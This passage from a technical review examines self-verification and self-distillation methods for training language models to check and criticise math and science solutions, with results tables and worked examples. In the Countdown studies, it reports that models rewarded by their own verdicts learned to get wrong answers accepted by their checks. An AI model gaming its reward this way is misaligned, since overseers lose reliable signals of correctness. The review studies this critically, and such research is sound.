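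Success on contests may not carry over to more advanced mathematics either. Kong and colleagues tested verifiers on undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs. The best overall was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later DeepSeek model, but when it read each proof once, it rejected only 55.8% of the invalid ones for the right reasons.

### Training on a model's own approved solutions

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, removed the expert grades altogether. They took about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and coding from a public collection and threw away the answers. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote $n$ solutions to each question and put each solution through three checks:

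- The model reads only the solution, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real question.
- The model looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic.
- The model judges whether the solution is complete and correct.

The model repeats each check $v$ times, and a single "no" rejects the solution. Training then uses the first accepted solution to each question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over two held-out tests in each subject.

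| Solutions per question ($n$) | Repeats of each check ($v$) | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unfiltered) | none | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | +3.2 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 3 | +4.4 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| 8 | 1 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| 8 | 3 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
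| 8 | 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

The coding results give the clearest support for checking. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, and nearly every filter made it better. In mathematics and science, unfiltered training already helped, and extra checks had inconsistent effects. With one solution per question, five repeated checks did worse than three in all three subjects, probably because the stricter filter left too little training data.

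The large gain in mathematics also depends heavily on one test. With eight solutions per question, going from three repeats to five raised the gain on the 2026 AIME from 1.7 points to 10.0, but the score on the other test rose only from 45.7% to 46.0%. The +16.7 points in the paper's abstract is the sum of the gains on the two tests, not their average.

Lee and Liang also tried replacing the three checks with a single question, whether the solution was correct, and the average gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 points to 4.9. They conclude that the structure of the checks matters. They may well be right, but the three-part version also used four times as many calls to the model for each solution, so extra compute could explain some of the difference.

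Running the same checks on test problems, without training, took up to 168 calls per problem. The trained model needed only one call and did better in five of six comparisons across three model sizes. The gains in mathematics were smaller for the other two sizes, at 3.2 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 4.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Lee and Liang still relied on some human-supplied answers, because they used labelled tests to choose which version of each trained model to keep. They warn that this kind of training can reinforce a model's systematic mistakes. They also ran only one cycle of writing, filtering and training. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrinks almost to zero within a few rounds, which is a reason to doubt that more cycles would keep producing gains.

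### Checking the steps with a program

Xinyu Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, ran five rounds and left the checking to a program. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school word problems. The program kept a solution only if it passed four checks:

- The final answer matches the known answer.
- At least 80% of the calculations that the program can read are correct when it recomputes them.
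- Quantities don't change value without explanation between distant steps.
- The numbers make sense, so that, for example, there is no negative count of people.

Only the first of the four checks needs a known answer. In the first round, the other three rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct answers. Accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 80.5% to 91.0% over the five rounds, but levelled off at about 86% when solutions were filtered by the answer alone. MATH-500, a set of harder problems not used in training, measures how far the improvement carried over.

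| Solutions kept for training | Needs known answers? | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | No | 45.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 42.8 | 41.4 |
| Those with the most common answer | No | 45.5 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| Those with the correct answer | Yes | 45.5 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
| Those passing all four checks | Yes | 45.5 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 51.2 |

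Checking the steps was the only approach that kept improving. But the study never ran the three label-free checks without the check against known answers, so it doesn't show that they could replace those answers. The best result without known answers came from a majority vote, which peaked in the second round.

The starting score of 45.5% is also suspiciously low. Lee and Liang measured 88.4% on the same test for a closely related model, but they allowed about 32,000 tokens per solution. Xinyu Zhang allowed 2,048 and trained only on solutions of up to 1,536 tokens, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish within the limit.

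Recomputing the arithmetic also misses errors that aren't arithmetical. The pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 would pass this check, because 16/64 does equal 1/4. The check also passes any solution with no calculation the program can read.

### Using the model's own verdict as the reward

In all these methods except DeepSeek's, the checks select examples for the model to imitate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead used the model's verdicts directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The task was Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number no more than once. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 17, the answer 2 × 5 + 7 × (3 − 2) gives the right total but uses 2 twice, so a verifier has to check the numbers used as well as the total.

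He and colleagues trained two small models on about 4,000 Countdown puzzles. Both did much better when rewarded according to their own verdicts than when rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong answers that its checks accepted. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the method resists reward hacking. That seems too strong, since random guessing would also give the right verdict half the time, and few tasks are as easy to check as Countdown.

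The wording of the verification prompt mattered a great deal for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model. It learned with only one of two prompts, the one that told it not to look for its own solution and to reject blank or malformed answers immediately. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions learned with both prompts and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

In an earlier study, *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, using a fixed copy of it as the judge. With three of the four prompts they tried, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted. The fourth, the most explicit, worked about as well as a program that checked the answers exactly. On integration problems the model improved by 8% and then levelled off, which Simonds and colleagues attribute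 to the judge not improving along with it.

A program supplied the correct verdicts, so it was possible to tell which prompts had failed. Without such a program, someone would have to read the solutions to find out.

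## How can a reference solution teach a verifier to find errors?

A model can learn to judge solutions from right-or-wrong labels, but to learn to explain errors it needs examples of good explanations. DeepSeek relied on experts to grade explanations. In Wu and Raghunathan's self-trained verification, the model produces the examples itself. It criticises an attempt while it can see a correct solution, and is then trained to give similar criticism without access to the solution.

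One of their examples shows why a correct solution helps. A sequence begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The problem asks for the largest integer that doesn't exceed the sequence's limit. The generator answered 1010 because it took the limit to be the plain average of the first 2,020 terms, which is 1010.5. An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B accepted this answer.

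The true answer is 1347. The first term enters only one of the later averages, the second enters two, and the last of the starting terms enters 2,020, so the larger terms count for more. Weighting each term by the number of averages it enters gives

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 + \dots + 2020 \cdot 2020}{1 + 2 + \dots + 2020} = \frac{4041}{3} = 1347.$$

A version with two starting terms is easy to check by hand. The sequence 1, 2, 1.5, 1.75, 1.625 and so on approaches 5/3, while the plain average of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

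A verifier that sees only the attempt has to work out the weights itself, which amounts to solving the problem. If it also has the worked solution, it only has to notice that the solution weights the terms and the attempt doesn't. After training, the verifier rejected the answer 1010 without a reference and identified the assumption about the plain average as the mistake. But its explanation of why the assumption fails was vague, mentioning the repeated averaging but not the weights.

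### One model as teacher and student

The method uses two copies of one model with different prompts. The student verifier, $V_\theta$, receives the problem $x$ and the attempt $y$. The teacher, $V^\star$, also receives the reference solution $y^\star$. Researchers call such extra material privileged information because only the teacher receives it.

1. The generator writes attempts at the training problems.
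2. The student verifier reads an attempt and writes a verdict and feedback.
3. The teacher goes through the student's text and, at each point, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

This is on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student wrote the text on which training compares the two models. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, D_{\text{JS}}\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\big\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x, y, y^\star)\big),$$

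where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over problems and attempts, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it for distributions $P$ and $Q$, take their midpoint $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$, and then

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

Suppose the student would accept the answer 1010 with probability 0.8, and the teacher, which can see the weights, would accept it with probability 0.1. For the verdict alone, $P = (0.8, 0.2)$, $Q = (0.1, 0.9)$ and $M = (0.45, 0.55)$. The first sum is about 0.258 and the second about 0.293, so the divergence is about 0.275 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The largest possible value is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. If training lowers the student's probability of accepting to 0.3, the divergence falls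 to about 0.032, and it reaches zero when the two probabilities are equal.

The same calculation applies to the words of the feedback, except that the distributions then cover every token the model could write next, so the signal contains much more information than a reward. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* that RLVR gives one score to a whole response, while a teacher's probabilities also cover the tokens the student didn't choose.

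Wu and Raghunathan add a second term that rewards correct verdicts. The verifier earns

$$R = \mathbb{1}\big[\,v = \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ has the correct answer}\,]\,\big],$$

which is 1 if it accepts a solution with the right answer or rejects one with a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning turns this reward into a loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$, and the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STV}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta),$$

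where $\lambda$ sets how much the verdict reward counts.

The two terms can conflict. When the pupil cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, the verdict reward favours "accept", but a teacher who can see a proper solution may well reject the working.

The verdict reward also provides little information when most attempts are wrong. Wu and Raghunathan trained on problems that Qwen3-8B solves less than 20% of the time, so a verifier that rejected every first attempt would be right more than 80% of the time. This may partly explain why training on verdicts alone helped only marginally in their experiments. They report results for the verdict reward alone and for both terms together, but not for imitation alone, so it isn't clear how much the verdict reward adds to imitation.

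### Why copying the teacher's texts failed

A simpler way to use the teacher is to have it write verdicts and feedback, then train the student to reproduce them, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Wu and Raghunathan tried this and found no gain over an untrained verifier.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning trains the student only on text the teacher wrote. At test time the student writes its own text, and once it departs from what the teacher would have written, it has to continue from openings that weren't in its training data. On-policy distillation starts from the student's own openings, so the teacher's probabilities show how to continue them.

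Another of their examples makes this plausible. A watch that loses 2½ minutes a day is set right at 1 p.m. on March 15, and the problem asks how many minutes to add when it shows 9 a.m. on March 21. The untrained verifier first rejected the generator's wrong answer, but then went through the calculation, called one step after another correct, and ended by endorsing the answer. A teacher that could see a reference might give "correct" a low probability at each of those points. The teacher would seldom write such a passage itself, so a student that only copied the teacher's texts would get little practice at recovering from one.

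The experiment doesn't establish this explanation. The successful verifier also received the verdict reward, so the two methods may have differed in more than whose texts they used. Wu and Raghunathan say it is still debated whether on-policy methods beat fine-tuning, and they make no general claim.

### What the student cannot see

A student without the reference can't copy everything a teacher does with it. Suppose two attempts look equally sound to the student, but the teacher rejects one because its answer differs from the reference. The student can't learn which one to reject, only to be less confident about attempts of that kind. It can still learn to find errors that show in the attempt itself, such as an unsupported assumption.

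A student that imitates a teacher with access to the reference solution may also pick up habits that make no sense without that access. *VISTA* (2026), which applies self-distillation to models that solve problems, includes two checks for this. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 reads 100 of the teacher's responses at each stage of training and counts those that openly rely on the hidden solution, with phrases such as "according to the reference". A student that learned to write this would be citing a document it doesn't have. The other check counts the tokens in the student's own valid, unaided solutions to which the teacher gives a probability of 5% or less. A high count would suggest that the reference has led the teacher to give low probability to sound steps merely because they differ from it, which is one reason to use more than one reference.

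In a verifier, the first problem would appear as feedback that states the correct answer as if the verifier had worked it out. The trained verifier never does this in the seven examples that Wu and Raghunathan print, but they chose those examples to show the method working, so the problem could still occur elsewhere.

The teacher can also be wrong. On-policy distillation rewards agreement with the teacher whether or not the teacher's preferences lead to correct results. Shi and colleagues argue that adding a separate reward for verified results barely corrects this, because one score per response carries far less information than the teacher's probabilities. Their method takes a group of responses to the same problem and computes the correlation $c$ between how strongly the teacher favours each response, relative to a fixed reference model, and whether the response passes an automatic check.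 If $c$ is positive, training moves further toward the teacher, and if it is negative, training holds back or reverses. This beat plain on-policy distillation on eight mathematics benchmarks with two teacher-student pairs. *PAST* (2026) instead adjusts the teacher itself, using verified results on the attempts where the student failed.

The full objective for self-trained verification adds a weighted reward to a distillation loss, a form that Shi and colleagues criticise. They studied models that solve problems, so their result may not apply to verifiers, where the automatic check covers a single accept-or-reject decision. Their remedy would also be of limited use for feedback, because an answer key can show whether a teacher favours correct verdicts but not whether its criticism is sound.

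Wu and Raghunathan don't report how often the teacher's own feedback is right, so their evidence that a reference helps a model find errors is indirect. It comes from the improvement in the students.

### What the trained verifier achieved

The experiments used math problems released with *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale reinforcement learning. Wu and Raghunathan had Qwen3-8B attempt each problem 32 times and kept those it solved at least once but less than 20% of the time ("Hard") and those it never solved ("Hardest"). After removing test problems that closely resembled training problems, they had about 150 test problems in each group. They ran 32 separate verification-refinement loops of up to 20 rounds on each problem.

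A problem the model never solved may still be within its reach. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 52% chance of failing 32 attempts in a row.

They repeated the experiment on SciKnowEval, a collection of questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, and chose Hard and Hardest questions the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent at the end of the loop, or after a single attempt where there was no verifier. A dash means they give no exact figure.

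| Generator | Verifier | Maths, Hardest | Maths, Hard | Science, Hardest | Science, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | – | – | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | untrained 8B | – | 20.6 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | trained 1.7B | – | 21.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | trained 4B | – | 26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | trained 8B | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |
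| Qwen3-235B-A22B | none | – | – | 8.0 | 23.6 |

Training the verifier clearly helped, but the abstract's claim that it "roughly doubles accuracy on hard math" fits only part of the results. Accuracy on the Hard problems rose by a third, from 20.6% to 27.4%. The doubling must come from the Hardest problems, where 5.5% is about eight problems out of 150.

The comparison with Qwen3-32B is weaker than it looks. On the Hard problems, the small model with an untrained verifier already beat the larger model working alone, by 20.6% to 17.8%, so the loop accounts for some of the lead. The loop also uses far more compute. It can involve 21 solutions by the 8B model, which take about five times the compute of one solution by the 32B model if all are equally long, not counting the verifier. The result shows that extra compute and a trained verifier can make up for a smaller generator, but not that this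 is more efficient than using a larger one, or that a larger one would gain less from the same loop.

The smaller verifiers are more interesting for oversight because they show that a model can give useful criticism to a generator twice its size, at least within one family of models. Before training, neither the 4B nor the 1.7B verifier did better than the 8B model checking itself. After training, the 4B verifier came within a point of the trained 8B verifier, and the 1.7B verifier roughly matched the untrained 8B verifier.

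Wu and Raghunathan also tried a version of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, in which GPT-5.2 graded the feedback, and saw little effect. DeepSeek had trained its meta-verifier on experts' grades, so this result is better evidence about GPT-5.2 as a substitute than about DeepSeek's method.

### How to read the science result

In relative terms, the rise from 1.5% to 21.0% is the largest in the paper, but it is also the hardest to interpret. About 75% of the questions in *SciKnowEval* (2024) are multiple-choice and another 7% are true-or-false. On such questions, knowing that an answer is wrong helps a lot. A correct rejection reveals the answer to a true-or-false question. With four options, a generator that guesses among the remaining three after a correct rejection will be right a third of the time, and it may get up to 20 rejections.

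The way the Hardest questions were selected makes this effect stronger. Qwen3-8B failed them in every attempt, so it probably keeps choosing the same wrong option on many of them. A verifier that only rejected that option could raise the score well above 1.5%. The untrained verifier evidently didn't, since accuracy with it was only 2.1%.

Wu and Raghunathan don't say how many of their selected questions were multiple-choice, so the size of this effect is unknown. They take the science results as a sign that the method addresses a weakness that isn't limited to mathematics. The results show that the trained verifier judges science answers better than the untrained one, but they are poor evidence that its feedback is better. The mathematics results don't have this problem, because every answer in the *DAPO* collection is an integer and guessing rarely works.

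### Better verdicts or better feedback?

A trained verifier could help by accepting fewer wrong solutions or by giving more useful criticism. Wu and Raghunathan looked at the two separately.

They measured the verdicts by coverage, the share of solutions that the verifier has accepted by a given round, and precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. At the same coverage, the trained verifier's precision was about three to five times the untrained verifier's. Only the trained verifier's precision rose from round to round.

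The rise in precision suggests that the attempts were getting better, the verifier was getting more selective, or both. With the weak checker described earlier, 19% of accepted solutions were correct however long the loop ran, because the attempts never improved. If the checker's criticism helped the generator get 10% of attempts right instead of 5%, that share would rise to 33%. The problems left in later rounds also tend to be harder, which by itself should lower precision.

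In the test with true verdicts, an untrained verifier's comments had added 5.2 points over a stock message on the Hard problems, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2. Because the verdicts were the same in both cases, this is the paper's best evidence that the method improves the criticism as well as the verdicts. More than half of the benefit of written feedback was there before training.

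The printed examples suggest that there is still a lot of room for improvement. On the watch problem, the generator calculated the loss as if 140 hours had passed. But that was the time shown by the watch, which runs slow, so the real time was slightly longer. The exact correction is 336/23 minutes, while the generator's was 175/12. The trained verifier rejected the solution, as the untrained one had, but its feedback first called 140 hours incorrect and then derived 140 hours as the correct figure. The feedback was right that the correction should depend on the actual elapsed time, but wrong that the mistake was using hours instead of days. A generator might find the error from this, but it would have to ignore half of the advice.

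### Did revision produce anything new?

A loop can raise accuracy just by sharpening, which means concentrating on answers the model already favoured. Wu and Raghunathan argue that their loop does more than sharpen. Choosing among fresh attempts can only sharpen, and revision did better than this for two of their three generators.

They also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs gives a correct answer. Sharpening tends to lower pass@k for large $k$ because the runs become more alike. In their strongest setting, pass@k generally rose over the first ten rounds. For larger $k$ it then peaked and declined, and this happened later for harder problems. So revision reached some answers that the first attempts had missed, but too many rounds began to reduce variety.

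Neither test includes a majority vote, which was a strong competitor to verification in other studies. The omission probably matters less here than elsewhere, because the most common answer will often be wrong on problems that a model solves less than 20% of the time.

### Training the generator inside the loop

A trained verifier can also help train the generator. In what Wu and Raghunathan call verifier-in-the-loop training, the generator writes a solution, revises it using the verifier's feedback, and is rewarded if its final answer is correct. The verifier stays fixed, so this does not yet test rewarding a verifier for the improvement it brings about.

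They began with a copy of Qwen3-8B already trained with ordinary RLVR until it stopped improving. As expected, the new training made it better at using feedback, but it also improved its first attempts, before any feedback. First-attempt accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard ones. Continuing with ordinary RLVR brought no gain. With up to 20 rounds of feedback, accuracy on the Hardest problems reached 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for the generator that had continued with RLVR.

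Wu and Raghunathan suggest that learning from diagnostic feedback builds more general reasoning skills. Revision may also help more mechanically, by giving RLVR more problems to learn from. RLVR gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt in a group fails. If a generator solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, a group of eight contains a success only about 15% of the time. If revision raises the success rate to 10%, that figure becomes 57%. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

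The comparison with longer RLVR may also be less even than it seems. Wu and Raghunathan describe it in one place as using the same compute and in another as using the same number of additional training steps. These aren't the same, because a step with several rounds of revision uses more compute than a step with single attempts. But ordinary RLVR had already levelled off, so more compute might not have changed the result much.

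### How much the references mattered

The most revealing experiment removed the reference solutions. The generator criticised its own attempts, with no trained verifier, and learned from its own corrections. Another experiment used the references differently, by having the generator practise continuing from the first half of a correct solution. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the Hard and Hardest problems.

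| Further training after RLVR | Uses reference solutions? | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| In the loop, with the generator's own feedback | No | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Continuing from half a reference solution | Yes | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | Yes | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Training with the trained verifier gained 7.5 points on first attempts, and training with the generator's own feedback gained 6.1. So about 80% of the gain needed no reference solutions and no trained verifier. Wu and Raghunathan likewise write on the project's website that the loop itself drives most of the improvement in training. They give no margin of error for the remaining 1.4 points, which is a small difference on about 300 problems.

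After 20 rounds, the trained verifier's lead was larger, at 3.9 points. The system using that verifier had learned from better feedback and was also receiving better feedback during the test. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but the small gap on first attempts suggests that most of the lead comes from having the better verifier during the test.

References clearly help to train a verifier that will keep working alongside a generator, but they seem to matter much less for improving the generator. The version without references shows that a generator can improve without worked solutions to learn from. But it still needed the correct final answers to supply the reward, so it doesn't show that a generator can improve without an answer key.

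### Where the reference solutions came from

How hard it is for the teacher to find the error depends on what it sees. If it sees only the number 1347, it can tell that 1010 is wrong, but it still has to find the faulty assumption itself. With the worked solution, it can check the faulty one against it line by line. Wu and Raghunathan argue that a reference turns solving into comparing, but this holds only if the teacher sees the worked solution.

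Their notation leaves this open, because they introduce $y^\star(x)$ as the "ground-truth answer" and later use the same symbol for the reference solution that the teacher reads. The source of the problems doesn't settle it either. *DAPO* describes its collection as 17,000 problems, "each paired with an integer as the answer". The team gathered them from the web and competition pages, partly by hand, and a language model rewrote questions with more complicated answers so that the answers became integers. The description mentions no worked solutions.

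But the teacher probably saw written solutions for at least the problems in the half-solution experiment. Wu and Raghunathan must have had such solutions, because a generator can't continue from half a solution if the reference is only an integer. They don't say who or what wrote the solutions, and there is no such indirect evidence for the science questions.

The origin of the reference solutions matters because the paper presents the method as avoiding both human grading and help from a stronger model. If people wrote the solutions, the method depends on expert work for every training problem, which gets scarcer as problems get harder. If a stronger model wrote them, the verifier is learning indirectly from that model, and the method involves less self-improvement than its name suggests.

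A model could perhaps write its own references by producing solutions until one matches the answer key. This fails by definition on the Hardest problems, where 32 attempts had produced no match. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) warns that a matching solution "certifies only end-task correctness, not reasoning quality". It may contain mistakes that didn't change the final answer, and two matching solutions may contradict each other. A teacher comparing an attempt with such a reference could mark a sound step as wrong because it differs from an unsound step in the reference.

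### One model family at 8B

People no longer grade the criticism in this method, but training still requires an answer key to select the problems, label the verdicts, and reward the generator. After training, the verifier needs neither answers nor reference solutions, so it could check solutions to problems that nobody has solved. It is unclear whether it would do so reliably, because every test used problems with known answers, most of them similar to the training problems.

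All the trained models also belong to the Qwen3 family and have at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models were tested only unaided, for comparison. Wu and Raghunathan showed that the trained verifier also helped a better generator, the copy that RLVR had improved, which started from 10.8% on the Hardest problems and 37.2% on the Hard ones. But that copy was still the same 8B model, and a frontier model differs from it by much more than a round of training.

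Under this loss, the student learns only where the teacher, which sees the reference solution, would give a different output. If a stronger model already finds most errors in a set of problems without the reference, the two copies will give similar outputs and the student will learn little from those problems. Harder problems would restore the difference, but only as long as someone can supply correct solutions and the model can follow them well enough to use them.

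## Would several references work better than one?

A reference solution shows one way to solve a problem, and most problems have several, so multiple references might help. For example, a theorem can have two short proofs. Wu and Raghunathan list multiple references among their four signals but don't describe how to use them.

The sum of the first $n$ odd numbers is $n^2$. For instance, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

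- **By induction.** The claim holds for $n = 1$, because $1 = 1^2$. If the first $k$ odd numbers add up to $k^2$, adding the next one gives $k^2 + 2k + 1 = (k+1)^2$. So the claim holds for every $n$.
- **Directly.** Write the sum $S$ forwards, and write it again backwards underneath. Each of the $n$ columns adds up to $2n$, so $2S = 2n^2$ and $S = n^2$.

Suppose the teacher's reference is the induction proof and the attempt is the direct proof, which has no check at $n = 1$. A teacher that reasons about the attempt will still accept it, but one that mostly compares texts may report a missing base case. The student verifier would then learn to object to a valid method.

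Comparing texts can also make a bad proof look good. A model might copy the induction proof but leave out the check at $n = 1$. The result would match the reference almost word for word but be invalid. Without that check, the same argument would also prove the false formula $n^2 + 1$ for the sum, since adding $2k + 1$ to $k^2 + 1$ gives $(k+1)^2 + 1$.

### How much the choice of reference matters

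In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) measured how swapping references affects a model that is learning to solve problems by self-distillation. The teacher in this kind of training usually reads one complete solution. According to *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026), later methods inherited this default without justifying it.

Saadi and Wang took 500 mathematics problems that each had several verified solutions. Qwen3-8B attempted each problem unaided. A copy of the model then read the attempt twice, each time with a different valid solution in view, and Saadi and Wang compared the copy's next-token probabilities at 20 points. The choice of solution could change these probabilities substantially. In the example they print, the five most likely tokens under one solution and the five most likely under the other had only one in common.

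Some of this variation is harmless, since a solver may reasonably continue differently depending on the method it has just read. But whether an attempt is valid doesn't depend on the reference. If a verdict changed with the reference, it would be wrong in one of the two cases, though Saadi and Wang didn't test verdicts.

Their remedy still uses only one reference per problem. They make four copies of the reference, hide a random 30% of the tokens in each (40% for one model), and average the teacher's four predictions. This made the teacher less sensitive to the choice of reference on 80.4% of the problems. All four models improved, with average accuracy on three mathematics contests 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than with one complete reference. The contests have 90 problems in total, so the largest gain is about one problem.

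Averaging over several masked copies of the reference seems to matter more than the masking itself. For one model, accuracy was 40.1% with the complete reference, 40.3% with a single masked copy and 41.2% with four averaged together. But combining several versions of a reference doesn't always help. An earlier method, AVSD, combines a complete solution, a partial one and the bare answer. In Saadi and Wang's tests, it did worse than a single complete reference on mathematics for all four models, and slightly better on science.

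### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Some methods reward a generator's reasoning according to how probable it makes the reference answer, which avoids having to judge whether two answers match. These methods are meant for subjects such as law and chemistry, where a program often can't check a free-form answer.

The simplest version is VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The model writes its reasoning $z$, a program inserts the reference answer $y^\star$, and the reward is the probability that the model gives to that answer:

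$$R = \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the answer's $i$-th token, given everything before it. If only one string is correct, this is exactly the chance that the model's own answer would match. Training then has the same goal as RLVR with exact matching, but with less random noise.

Scoring reasoning by the probability the model then gives to a single reference answer can rank it wrongly when several strings are correct. Suppose the reference is 8/5. After one piece of reasoning, the model would write "8/5" with probability 0.10 and "1.6" with probability 0.85. After another, it would write "8/5" with probability 0.40, "1.6" with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer otherwise. The first leads to a correct answer 95% of the time but scores 0.10, while the second does so 45% of the time and scores 0.40. Adding "1.6" as a second reference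 and summing the two probabilities would change the scores to 0.95 and 0.45, which ranks the two correctly.

Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers for mathematics problems and found slight improvements. The benefit is probably larger elsewhere, because mathematical answers tend to be short and vary less than answers in prose. Their main training data included only answers of fewer than seven tokens.

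Long references cause a separate problem, because multiplying token probabilities gives longer references lower scores. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer earns 0.59, but a 200-token proof earns less than one billionth. Two other methods make the score less sensitive to length or to a single unlikely token. RLPR (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities. NOVER (Yang and colleagues) ranks a group of reasoning traces by perplexity, a measure of how surprising the reference is to the model. The table applies the three scores to Yu and colleagues' example of a three-token answer in which only the first token's probability changes. The perplexity row uses the standard definition.

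| Method | Score | Tokens at 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | Tokens at 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | Long answers and synonyms |
| RLPR | $(p_1 + \dots + p_n)/n$ | 0.537 | 0.550 | One word that reverses the meaning |
| NOVER | rank by $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$, lower is better | 5.41 | 3.17 | Groups in which every trace is bad |

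The product rises fivefold, although the model may only have become slightly more likely to use a particular synonym. The average barely changes, which helps with synonyms but is a problem when the answer depends on one word. Suppose the reference is "The drug does not help", and the model gives "not" a probability of 0.01 and every other word 0.9. The average is 0.72, even though the reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. RLPR subtracts the score that the reference gets without reasoning, which removes some of the credit for predictable wording. Ranking the traces avoids tiny rewards, but one trace always ranks first, even if all of them are wrong.

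The average still works fairly well in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, reports that RLPR scores a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time on general questions that people had labelled, compared with 69% for a model that judges whether answers match and 61% for a program with fixed rules. The review adds that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

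A longer list of acceptable answers wouldn't settle every case, because whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of $1 + 3.14$ and $1 + \pi$, which differ in an exact calculation but may be interchangeable in an applied one. Across four tests of answer checking, exact matching was right 57.4% of the time. The paper's method, which learns comparison rules from past errors, reached 93.1%. So even with the correct answer available, a good checker was wrong about 7% of the time, and comparing whole proofs is harder.

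### Three ways to combine references

Likelihood rewards score a generator's output with a number, but a verifier also has to learn what to write. Neither Saadi and Wang nor Wu and Raghunathan trained a verifier with several references, so the three designs below are proposals. Each design starts with $K$ copies of the teacher, each reading a different reference $y^\star_k$.

A training program could **average the teachers**. The student's target would be

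$$\bar V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k, \qquad V_k = V^\star(\cdot \mid x, y, y^\star_k).$$

It could instead **use the closest reference**, picking the one most similar to the attempt and ignoring the rest. Or it could **treat disagreement as a warning**, and hold back an attempt when the teachers' predictions are far apart. One measure of disagreement is the average divergence of the teachers from their own mean:

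$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\text{KL}}(V_k \,\|\, \bar V), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

With two teachers, $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their distributions. The table applies the three designs to the theorem about odd numbers. The probabilities that each teacher accepts the attempt are invented.

| Attempt | Teacher with induction proof | Teacher with direct proof | Average | Closest reference | Disagreement (nats) |
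|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proof (valid) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| Induction without the check at $n = 1$ (invalid) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

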